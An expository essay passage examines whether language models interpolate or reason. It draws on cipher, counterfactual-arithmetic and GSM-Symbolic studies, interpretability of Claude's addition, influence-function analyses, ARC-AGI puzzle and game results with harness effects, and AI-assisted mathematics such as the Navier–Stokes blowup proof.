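The three shifts that GPT-4 could decode are the three most common ones in web text. Moving letters back by two places is no harder than moving them back by three, so difficulty can't explain why GPT-4 could decode a shift of three but not a shift of two. This result is among the clearest experimental evidence for the first prediction of the interpolation view.

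GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with the 13-letter shift, even though the 13-letter shift is by far the most common in the web text that McCoy and colleagues searched. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may contain a different mix of documents. The 13-letter shift appears mostly on forums and the other two mostly in texts that explain ciphers, so the mix affects how often each shift appears in the training data.

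Other pairs of tasks showed similar gaps. GPT-4 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 76% accuracy, but from the second letters with only 3%. It got 33% right when asked to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and 0% when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. It sorted words into alphabetical order correctly 80% of the time and into reverse alphabetical order 32% of the time. Sorting numbers serves as a check, because people mention ascending and descending order about equally often online. GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending order.

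Accuracy also depended on how probable the answer was. With a shift of 13, it fell from 51% for ordinary sentences to 13% for sentences with unusual words in a scrambled order, although the decoding rule does not depend on meaning. GPT-4's wrong answers were sometimes good English. With a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning".

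McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. When a model can't decode the letters with certainty, its output depends on both how well each possible sentence fits the cipher and how likely that sentence is in English. If the right word fits the letters ten times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong word is 50 times as common in that position, the model will give the wrong word five times the probability of the right one.

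GPT-4 had to answer in these tests without writing out its working. When a model does write it out, letter by letter, a larger shift can require more steps. A shift of 13 is common but takes many steps, which helped Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, separate the effect of a shift's frequency from that of its complexity. They concluded that probability, memorisation and errors in individual steps all affect the result.

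*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) then repeated some of the tests with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared. O1-preview formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%.

The gap came back on harder versions of the tasks. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview sorted the list alphabetically much more reliably than in reverse. When the hidden sentence was an unlikely one, the model did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It almost always got second-letter acronyms right, but it used far more tokens on them than on the more common first-letter ones.

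McCoy and colleagues suggest that letting a model run Python code might remove the remaining effect. This would probably work for shift ciphers, because one short program can decode all 25 shifts equally well.

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took 11 tasks that models did well and changed one rule in each. In arithmetic, they changed the base. Ordinary numbers use base 10, where a column carries when it reaches ten, but in base 9 it carries at nine. To add 45 and 37 in base 9, start with 5 + 7, which is twelve, or one nine and three left over. The last digit is therefore 3, and the 1 carries to the next column, where 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. The answer is 83 instead of 82.

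The table shows GPT-4's accuracy at adding two-digit numbers.

| Prompt | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 82.3% | 23.4% | 100% | 38.4% | 63.0% |
| With written working | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| With working and 16 solved examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 mostly understood what base 9 was, since it could name the next number after a given one 90% of the time. Its low addition scores fit the familiarity prediction well, because programmers often use bases 8 and 16 but hardly anyone uses 9 or 11. Closeness to base 10 didn't help, and base 9 was the hardest of all, although it lies between two bases that GPT-4 handled much better. Being numerically between two familiar cases evidently doesn't put a task between them in latent space.

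The last row of the table weakens the case that familiarity explains the gap between base 9 and base 10. Sixteen solved examples cut that gap from about 60 points to less than 12. Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained and that the improvement was levelling off. But the examples didn't change the model's parameters, so the model must already have had most of what it needed for base 9 and failed to use it when given only the instruction.

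Complexity also affected accuracy. With written working but no examples, accuracy fell from 98.2% for two-digit numbers to 83.4% for four-digit numbers in base 10, and from 74.0% to 9.1% in base 16. Chollet's claim that complexity has nothing to do with success can't explain this, although the steeper fall in base 16 suggests that familiarity helps a model handle longer problems.

In another test, Wu and colleagues described a programming language identical to Python except that it counts the items in a list from one instead of zero, so item 1 of the list 7, 8, 9 is 7 rather than 8. GPT-4 correctly predicted the output of 73.5% of Python programs but only 24.8% of programs in the altered language. On 53 HumanEval problems where the change affected the solution, its success rate at writing programs fell from 82.5% to 40.5%. Other languages, such as R, count from one, so the rule presumably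 appeared often in GPT-4's training data, though not for Python.

The largest relative drop may have been in chess. GPT-4 was right 87.8% of the time when judging whether a series of opening moves was legal. When the knights and bishops swapped starting squares, its accuracy fell to 53.6%, compared with 50% for guessing, even though it always correctly identified where the swapped pieces started.

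Some of the altered tasks are harder than the originals. Sums in base 9, for example, have slightly more digits on average, and people would need more time for them too. Most of the altered scores were still above chance, and models that did better on the usual version of a task generally did better on the altered one. This suggests that some of the skill carries over, and Wu and colleagues don't conclude that models merely recite.

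### Riddles with a well-known answer

A model trained on a well-known riddle can give the original answer to an altered version. *Deep Learning with Python* describes how ChatGPT, for a few months after its release, answered that 10 kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers. The original trick question, which is all over the internet, compares one kilo of each, so "the same" is correct. Chollet's picture of a prompt as an address explains this mistake well. In this picture, the two questions lie close together in latent space because they differ by a single number, so they lead to the same stored answer.

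Chollet reports similar failures with the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, a host who knows where the prize is opens a losing door, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. He writes that models tend to recommend switching even in versions where there is no reason to, for example if the doors were made of glass.

Another example is a riddle that asks how many sisters each of Alice's brothers has if Alice has three brothers and two sisters. The answer is three, because Alice counts too. Chollet writes that models usually answer correctly with the numbers common online, but quickly go wrong with other numbers.

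In his view, developers fixed such failures one prompt at a time. He says more than 25,000 people work full time reviewing models' mistakes and writing better answers, a process he calls whack-a-mole. If he were right, models should keep failing on altered tasks that nobody had thought to fix. But o1-preview scored 99.9% on second-letter acronyms, which is hard to explain this way unless OpenAI trained it specifically on that obscure task. Reinforcement learning on many kinds of problems is a more likely cause.

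### School problems with new details

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) altered problems on a larger scale. It turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, into templates with replaceable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions from each template.

They also made harder versions with extra conditions. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. A harder version lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes and takes 25% off any bill above $10, so the same call costs $18. Another set of questions adds a detail that sounds relevant but isn't.

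| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some original questions may have been in the models' training data, which would explain why scores fell when only the names and numbers changed. They conclude that models match patterns from training instead of reasoning logically.

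The drops in that column are weak evidence for such a strong conclusion. A score of 88% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3 points, so Phi-3.5-mini's fall of 6 points could be partly luck. GPT-4o's score hardly changed. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova et al., ICLR Blogposts, 2025) argued that several of the reported differences were not statistically significant.

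Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that the disagreement is about what reasoning is. Ivanova and colleagues treat each answer as a weighted coin toss. Mirzadeh and colleagues think that someone who truly understands a school problem should get every version right, so any variation is a sign that understanding is missing. They accept that their results are not significant on the coin-toss assumption. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez re-evaluated 20 open-weight models and also found that the drops were often statistically weak. They attributed the drops partly to biases in the dataset, but identified some specific kinds of failure.

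The drops in accuracy caused by irrelevant details are far too large to be due to chance. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average, which doesn't affect the total of 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted them and answered 185. School problems rarely include a number that the solution doesn't need, so one would expect a model that follows familiar patterns to make this mistake.

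Some of these questions are confusing, however. In one, the problem is to find how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. A careful person might also assume the donation is supposed to matter.

Reasoning training narrowed the gap but did not close it. Adding an irrelevant detail lowered o1-preview's accuracy by about 15 points, compared with 57 for Gemma 2 9B. O1-preview handled the extra conditions almost perfectly, while Gemma's accuracy fell by nearly half.

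These scores are from 2024, though the blog post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* notes that people still often cite them. Because o1-preview is also the newest model in McCoy and colleagues' tests, the best evidence about familiarity in later reasoning models comes from other tasks. GPT-5, from 2025, translated invented languages equally well into common and rare word orders, but did worse with less familiar alphabets. In 2026, GPT-5.4 failed at almost every problem in rare programming languages until it could run and test its programs. Familiarity therefore still matters when a task is near the limit of what a model can do. Sums in base 9 and riddles about feathers are presumably well within that limit for models that can prove old conjectures.

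### How a large model adds

Chollet writes in *Deep Learning with Python* that state-of-the-art language models add numbers with only about 70% accuracy unless they can run code. In his view, they estimate the answer by interpolating between sums in their training data, because a chain of smooth geometric transformations is a poor way to represent carrying and other discrete steps.

The figure was too low by the time the book came out in 2025. Chollet doesn't name a model or say how long the numbers are, but his example, 4357 + 8936, uses four-digit numbers. In Wu and colleagues' 2023 tests, GPT-4 got 83.4% of four-digit sums right, and all 1,000 two-digit sums. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that 98.9% of the calculations in Gemma 2 9B's solutions to GSM8K problems were correct.

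High accuracy alone doesn't refute the claim that models add by interpolation. The small network that learned addition modulo 113 is better evidence against it, because that network developed an exact method. To test the claim for a large model, one has to look at how the model gets its answers.

Lindsey and colleagues, who found the planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, also studied how the model does addition, using a prompt that asked for 36 + 59 with no written working. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, with features for "about 36" and "about 60" activating a feature for sums of around 92. The other uses only the last digits. Features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which makes answers ending in 5 more probable. Together, the paths produce 95.

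Combining the paths gives an exact answer even though one is imprecise. For example, if the rough path narrows the sum to the ten numbers from 88 to 97 and the other path gives a last digit of 5, the sum must be 95.

The rough path resembles the interpolation that Chollet describes, since similar inputs give similar outputs. The last-digit path works more like a memorised table, with only 100 entries, one for each pair of digits, to cover all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers. Claude therefore doesn't need to have seen 36 + 59 in training to add the numbers correctly. The last-digit features were also active in text that requires addition but has no explicit sum, such as a citation where the year of publication follows from the volume number.

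When asked how it had found the answer, Claude described the method that children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens, but it had not used that method. It presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, while training separately shaped how it adds. A model's description of its own method is therefore poor evidence about whether it interpolates.

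### Which documents a model learns reasoning from

Another approach is to ask which training documents made an answer more likely. The direct method would be to remove one document, train the model again and see what changed, which is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated the effect using influence functions, a technique from statistics:

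influence of a document = −(∇f)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L

Here L is the model's prediction error on the document, and f measures the probability the model assigns to its answer. The term −H⁻¹∇L estimates how the parameters would shift if the document counted slightly more in training. H describes how sharply error on the rest of the training data rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Multiplying the shift by ∇f gives the estimated change in the answer's probability.

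"Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models" studied two models made by the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and ranked 5 million documents from the training data by their influence on each answer. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions were two-step sums such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, or simple equations. The models wrote out their working.

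The answers to factual questions often appeared in the 500 most influential documents (for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one). The answers to mathematical questions almost never appeared there, even when they were somewhere in the 5 million documents, and the results of the intermediate steps usually didn't either.

The influential documents for mathematics questions often showed how to do that type of problem. For most of the slope questions, the 100 most influential documents included several with a formula or code for calculating a slope. A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with others that used different numbers. This pattern was strong in three of the four combinations of model and task, and weaker for either the smaller model's sums or the larger model's equations. Influence on factual answers did not carry over from one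 question to another.

Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models' approach to these problems is unlike retrieval, which is convincing if it means that the models don't look up answers. The absence of the answers from the most influential documents doesn't prove this on its own, because a fact such as 7 − 4 = 3 appears in so many documents that no single one would have much influence, even if the model had memorised it. The overlap in influential documents between questions with different numbers is stronger evidence, since memorised answers wouldn't produce it.

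The finding is compatible with Chollet's vector programs, which a model could learn from this kind of document. It is harder to reconcile with his statement that a model is helpless without a "direct equivalent" in its training data, unless a general formula for slopes counts as a direct equivalent of every slope problem.

The study's 5 million documents are only a sample of the training data, its influence scores are estimates, and its problems were easy, and the models usually got them right. The study does not show that a model could work out a procedure that no document describes.

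### Interpolation or an imperfect algorithm

Frequency effects don't prove that models interpolate, though they are often taken as proof. A model that had learned a general algorithm imperfectly would show them too, because it would have to learn each part of the algorithm from examples and would learn the rarer parts less well.

Suppose a model adds four-digit numbers column by column, using the correct method. It gets each column right 99.9% of the time when the digits are common ones and 95% of the time when they are rare. It will answer 99.6% of the common sums correctly, but only 81% of the rare ones. A gap of about 18 points could therefore arise without any interpolation between stored sums.

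Even a controlled experiment on frequency would not show whether a model interpolates or uses an imperfect algorithm. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same text, but swap how often 23 and 24 appear for one copy. If accuracy on the two numbers also swapped, the experiment would show that frequency was the cause, which Razeghi and colleagues could not show. But both kinds of model would respond this way, because both learn from examples.

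A model's mistakes can be evidence of whether it computes a sum or only blends similar ones. If Claude's path for estimating the rough size of the sum failed while its path for the last digit worked, its answer to 36 + 59 would be 85 or 105, exactly 10 away from the correct 95. A model that only blended similar sums would be more likely to give a closer wrong answer, such as 94 or 96.

In one of its mistakes with the 2-letter shift, GPT-4 decoded "Well, if they don't come, so be it" as "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it". The first two words are correct, and they would have been gibberish if GPT-4 had used the more familiar shift of 1 or 3. It seems to have applied the right rule to part of the sentence and filled in the rest with plausible English.

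## The ARC-AGI puzzles and games

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure what a model can do when it has nothing similar to interpolate from. Each problem has its own rules, which ordinary people can work out without training but nobody can look up. The first two versions, from 2019 and March 2025, are puzzles on coloured grids, and the third, from March 2026, is a set of simple video games. The best models now score above 95% on all three versions, so the disagreement is mostly about why they score so high.

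### A puzzle and a game

In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of input and output grids and has to produce the output for a new input. The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. An easy puzzle might show green outlines on a black background. In the outputs, the black cells inside a closed outline turn yellow, while those inside an outline with a gap stay black. The solver has to notice this rule and apply it to a grid with different outlines. A language model receives the grids as rows of digits, with 0 for black and 3 for green, for example.

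The rules depend only on ideas that people learn very early in life, such as objects, symmetry, and the difference between inside and outside. Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. The Foundation's technical paper on the games, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first version. They take about 300 seconds to solve one from the second version, because it requires several steps of reasoning.

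In the games, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and chooses one action per turn, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. In the public game ls20, for example, the player steers a block through a maze to a door. The door opens only if the symbol the player carries matches the one on the door, and certain tiles change the player's symbol. The player has three lives and has to discover all this by moving around. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

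The scoring rewards players who need few moves. To score a model on a level, the number of moves a fairly typical successful human tester needed is divided by the number the model took, and the result is squared. If the person needed 10 moves and the model takes 20, the model gets 25%, and if it takes 100, it gets 1%. Later levels count for more. A model can therefore solve some levels and still get a tiny score. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total, so a model that completed only the first level of every game, with three times as many moves as the human, would score 0.7%.

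The Foundation's claim that people score 100% means that every game is solvable, since a game qualified only if at least two of its ten testers finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the Foundation's records that the average tester scored only 48% on the public games.

### From 5% to almost 100%

GPT-3 scored 0% on the first version in 2020, and GPT-4o reached only 5% in 2024. Yet the winner of a 2020 contest had already solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3". He also expected o3 to score much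 lower on the second version, possibly below 30%.

The second version took longer to solve. The Foundation holds an annual contest for systems that run offline, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the winning score for 2025 as 24%, at $0.20 per puzzle. On 4 December 2026, the Foundation announced that four teams had passed 85%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%. Commercial models had reached this level a few months earlier, and ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July.

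When the games came out in March 2026, the best models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% on 9 July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later. In early September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

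Astra was too efficient to have won by trying moves at random until something worked. But the scoring counts only moves in the game, and a model can do any amount of thinking between them. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game, while the Foundation paid its human testers about $20 per game.

### What reasoning adds, in Chollet's account

*ARC-AGI-3* gives the Foundation's interpretation of the first jump in scores. It describes base models as "limited to memorization and interpolative retrieval" and unable to solve even elementary tasks unlike those in their training data. As evidence, it notes that the latest base models still did poorly on the first version of the puzzles in March 2026. Reasoning models can adapt to some new tasks because they work on a problem before they answer.

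Chollet gave a more detailed explanation when he announced o3's results. He thinks older models can only "memorize, fetch, apply" their vector programs, while a new task needs a new program. In the puzzle with the green outlines, a base model would need a stored program for filling closed outlines with yellow. A reasoning model could write instructions (find each outline, check it for gaps, and colour the inside if there are none) and then follow them. Chollet suggested that o3 searches through many such chains of reasoning, probably with another model to judge which are promising, but he called this speculation.

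The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 can't show that reasoning alone explains the difference in their scores. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and the Foundation hadn't tested a version without that training. o3 also used far more computing, since even the run that used less made six attempts at every puzzle.

Small models offer a cleaner test. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a transformer on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, so they knew exactly what it had learned. They then trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. The resulting model solved new problems that the original rarely solved, even when the original was given many more attempts. Repeatedly training the original on its own correct answers helped at first, but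 the gains soon levelled off.

These results support Chollet's claim that reasoning models can do something base models can't. But the new ability came from further training, while his account of o3 emphasises search during the task. The type of training data also matters. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond In-Distribution Success* that models trained only on questions and answers did almost perfectly on familiar kinds of problems but failed badly on new combinations, even after more than 10 million examples. Performance on new combinations depended strongly on how finely the training data divided the reasoning into steps.

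If Chollet is right about base models, the limit he describes would apply to models that answer immediately or never learned to use written steps well, not to all networks with frozen parameters. A reasoning model also has frozen parameters and produces one token at a time. It differs in how much it writes before answering and in how developers trained it to do so.

In *ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet and his colleagues also say that reasoning models can automate work only in fields that the base model's knowledge covers well and where a computer can check the answers. They contrast this with human reasoning, which they say doesn't depend on knowledge of a field. Five months after the paper came out, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the games without being told their rules. The paper's position is consistent with this result only if Astra had learned enough about games of this kind in training.

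### Signs that models know the format

The Foundation had already found evidence that models' training data included information about the puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only digits and didn't mention ARC-AGI or colours. The model's reasoning nevertheless referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours those digits stand for in the ARC-AGI puzzles. It must have learned this mapping from its training data.

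This shows that Gemini had learned the format, but learning that 3 means green isn't enough to work out which rule a new puzzle follows. The Foundation's more serious suspicion is that models were trained on puzzles similar to those in the first two versions of ARC-AGI, whether or not developers intended it. Developers can have a model invent and solve puzzles, check the solutions by computer and then train on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, almost any new one will be similar to something from training, even if the test puzzles stay secret.

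The later contest results make this more plausible. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for the second version. Such a small model can't know much about the world, so a fair score on these puzzles evidently doesn't require broad knowledge or general intelligence.

The Foundation tried to prevent this kind of familiarity in the games. Designers avoided anything that resembled an existing video game, and they made the private games differ from the 25 public ones. As a practical test, they considered two games probably not distinct enough if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. For example, two games with separate 300-line solutions would fail if a single 300-line program could solve both.

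This is unusually close to what a fair test of the third prediction needs, which is a definition of "close equivalent" fixed before the results were known. However, it compares the games only with one another. An outsider couldn't apply it to everything in a model's training data, and OpenAI may have trained Astra on many similar artificial games. The paper also acknowledges a small risk that test games leak when the Foundation runs them on a company's servers, as it did with Astra. In the 2026 contest, where systems ran offline on a separate secret set, the best score on the games was 72.56%.

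Skill at the puzzles doesn't guarantee skill at the games. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 97.5% and 92.5% on the two sets of puzzles but only 7.8% on the games. In November, a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 81.7% on the second set of puzzles and 2.55% on the games. This gap is weaker evidence for the familiarity explanation than it first seems, because the games also require a player to remember what happened earlier, and the way the Foundation ran the test made this very difficult.

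### Memory between moves

OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly and found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and the short replies it had written, but it had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the text exceeded 175,000 characters. A single frame has 4,096 cells, so the model could see at most its last 42 frames or so.

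OpenAI changed two settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning and summarised the record when it got too long. These changes raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it wrote to about a sixth. The model also completed all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted general settings available to all users, but not harnesses made for the test or containing knowledge about it. The Foundation's standard harness keeps only the notes a model writes. The Foundation now also runs models with what it calls a provider adapter, which preserves their reasoning.

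| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The low scores before September were therefore partly due to forgetting, which has little to do with whether a task is familiar. But the models themselves must also have improved a great deal, because with their reasoning preserved, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the harder private ones. Raising Astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum made a large difference only when its memory was poor. Its score rose from 38.6% to 62.7% with the standard harness but stayed above 98% with the adapter.

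A team at Duke University built a harness that lets a model search its record of the game with Python code. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. The Foundation concluded that the model could read the grids well enough and that strategies people had built for certain games did not carry over to others.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had more consistent success with a harness called Schema. It makes a model write the rules of a game as a program, test the program against the game so far, and use it to plan moves. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 99% on the public games in July without changing the models' parameters. Some of that score comes from the procedure, because Zeng and colleagues reran low-scoring games on the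 second model and kept the better result. Harness designers can also study the public games in advance.

Still, Schema shows that models available in July already had most of the abilities needed to play these games, but didn't use them well without help. GPT-6 Astra seems to do something similar by itself. According to ARC Prize, it described the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the game and plan moves. The Foundation had predicted in *ARC-AGI-3* that the best ideas from harnesses would end up inside models, as happened when step-by-step prompting developed into reasoning models.

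### Whether the boundary moved

Critics of Chollet complain that he moves the boundary whenever a model crosses it. In 2023, he described language models in general as stores of vector programs. After o3's success, he applied the limit only to models that don't reason while they work on a problem. In March 2026, the Foundation said that reasoning models were still confined to fields they knew. After the results on the games, it began work on a fourth version, planned for early 2027. This version is meant to test whether models can create new ideas instead of applying known ones, which the Foundation calls the "invention gap".

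Part of this complaint is unfair, because the tests are supposed to get harder. *ARC-AGI-3* defines the goal of the series as measuring the remaining gap between AI and people, which it describes as a moving target by definition. Chollet said in 2024 that the process would end, and general AI would have arrived, when nobody could devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

He had already argued that the best route to general AI was a search over programs guided by deep learning, and he saw o3 as a version of this, so he did not make up his explanation of o3 just to save his theory. He also pointed out that o3 differed from what he had imagined, because its programs were written in ordinary language and no computer could run them to check whether they worked.

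But revising a theory counts against it in a way that revising a test doesn't. Suppose the claim is that models can't handle unfamiliar tasks, and models then handle tasks that the claim's own supporters designed to be unfamiliar. Either the claim was wrong about those models or the tasks were more familiar than they seemed. The Foundation's statement about reasoning models is the most vulnerable to this objection. It wrote in the same paper that even the latest ones had limited ability to deal with new domains, and it presented the games as a test of that ability.

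The scores themselves are also open to doubt. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) describes how the startup Poetiq reached 75% on the public puzzles of the second version with GPT-5.2, after adjusting both its prompts and its code. If most of the progress comes from developers' efforts to beat the tests, the scores are weak evidence of how models handle new tasks in general, and Chollet has less to revise. The same argument weakens the evidence he took from the tests, because if special preparation can turn a low score into a high one, the low score may have reflected poor preparation more than limited intelligence.

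### Turning an unfamiliar task into familiar steps

Compositional generalisation is the ability to solve new problems by combining familiar parts. In July 2026, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab argued in *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers* that this ability can come from a harness, the software that controls what the model sees and how the work is divided. As shashikant86 summarises the argument in *RLM Code*, better generalisation can come either from training a larger model on more tasks or from the harness.

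Zhang and Khattab's main example is a recursive language model, which writes code that cuts a long text into pieces, calls a model on each piece and combines the answers. Suppose a model learned to count spam messages in files of 50 emails and then receives a file of 1,000. It can divide the file into 20 parts of 50, count the spam in each and add the results. They describe each call as "locally in-distribution", meaning that it resembles the training data even though the whole task doesn't.

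Hurley (2026), in *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy*, lists two claimed consequences of this. A model trained on short inputs should still work on inputs 8 to 32 times longer, and a strategy learned in one field should carry over to any other task that divides up in the same way. Ben Burtenshaw reproduced both effects with a 4-billion-parameter model. After training on 32,000-token texts, the model did better on 256,000-token texts and on a different task, detecting spam.

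Hurley tested a possible drawback, that two tasks could look alike to the harness but need different methods. You can count the emails that contain a link by adding up the totals for each part. That method fails for counting the people who sent emails, because the same person can appear in several parts. If Alice and Bob send emails in the first part and Alice, Bob and Carol in the second, adding 2 and 3 gives 5, but there are only 3 senders.

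Hurley expected a model trained to use the harness to make this mistake more often than the original model. Both made it equally often, in 2 of 13 cases in one run and 1 of 13 in another. Hurley considers the question open because the accuracy scores changed so much between the two runs. *Harnesses Are Not Uniformly Better* does report a drawback of dividing up the work. More elaborate harnesses sometimes made agents less successful, and agents could do better when the harness specified only the first few steps.

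The interpolation view's third prediction is that models solve only problems with a close equivalent in their training data. If Zhang and Khattab are right, this can hold for each call to a model while the system as a whole solves problems with no such equivalent. Liang and colleagues' small models behaved this way, as did the coding agents that wrote Brainfuck by way of Python.

This version of the prediction is easier to defend, but it rules out much less. Any computer program consists of simple, familiar operations, so almost any problem with a known kind of solution can be broken into familiar steps. The hard part is finding the right steps, and the theory would need to specify which problems a model can't break down correctly.

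It also matters who divides the task into steps. When people design a harness for a particular kind of task, some of the intelligence is theirs, which is why Chollet excludes such harnesses from the official scores. The provider adapter only preserves a model's reasoning and gives it no strategy for the games, so GPT-6 Astra had to find the steps itself. A supporter of the interpolation view can reply, as with the invented languages, that the model ran a familiar general program of exploring, forming a hypothesis and testing it. But if that counts as interpolation, the view no longer rules out success on any game that a person could learn to play.

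## New mathematics and scientific discovery

The designers of the ARC-AGI games knew how to win them, but nobody had published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before November 2026, so a model could hardly have copied one from its training data. AI solved several famous open problems that year. These results may be evidence against the prediction that models solve only problems with a close equivalent in their training data, but how strong the evidence is depends on how much of the method mathematicians already had. A new proof can consist entirely of published techniques, and the gap it closes may be small.

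### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the question had been open for roughly 90 years when one of the company's internal models proved that such a flow can blow up. The proof, published on 8 September, lets a smooth outside force act on the fluid. The rules of the million-dollar Millennium Prize appear to allow this, though Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls it a "controversial loophole".

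A promising method for this version of the problem was already public. In *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, Tao (2026) credits it to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The equations can be written as N(u) = f, where u is the flow and f is the outside force. The method starts with a smooth flow and adds a small, fine ripple that emerges shortly before the blowup. As Tao (2026) explains in a shorter post, the flow amplifies the ripple exponentially, while the ripple barely affects the flow. If the ripple grows large but requires only a tiny extra force, one can repeat the step with finer and finer ripples. In the limit, u blows up while f stays smooth.

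Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's earlier results on similar equations needed a force that was not perfectly smooth. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University then used several language models to find a variant of these results that worked with a smooth force for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Tao thought this variant would very likely extend to Navier–Stokes. OpenAI published its proof within a day of his post.

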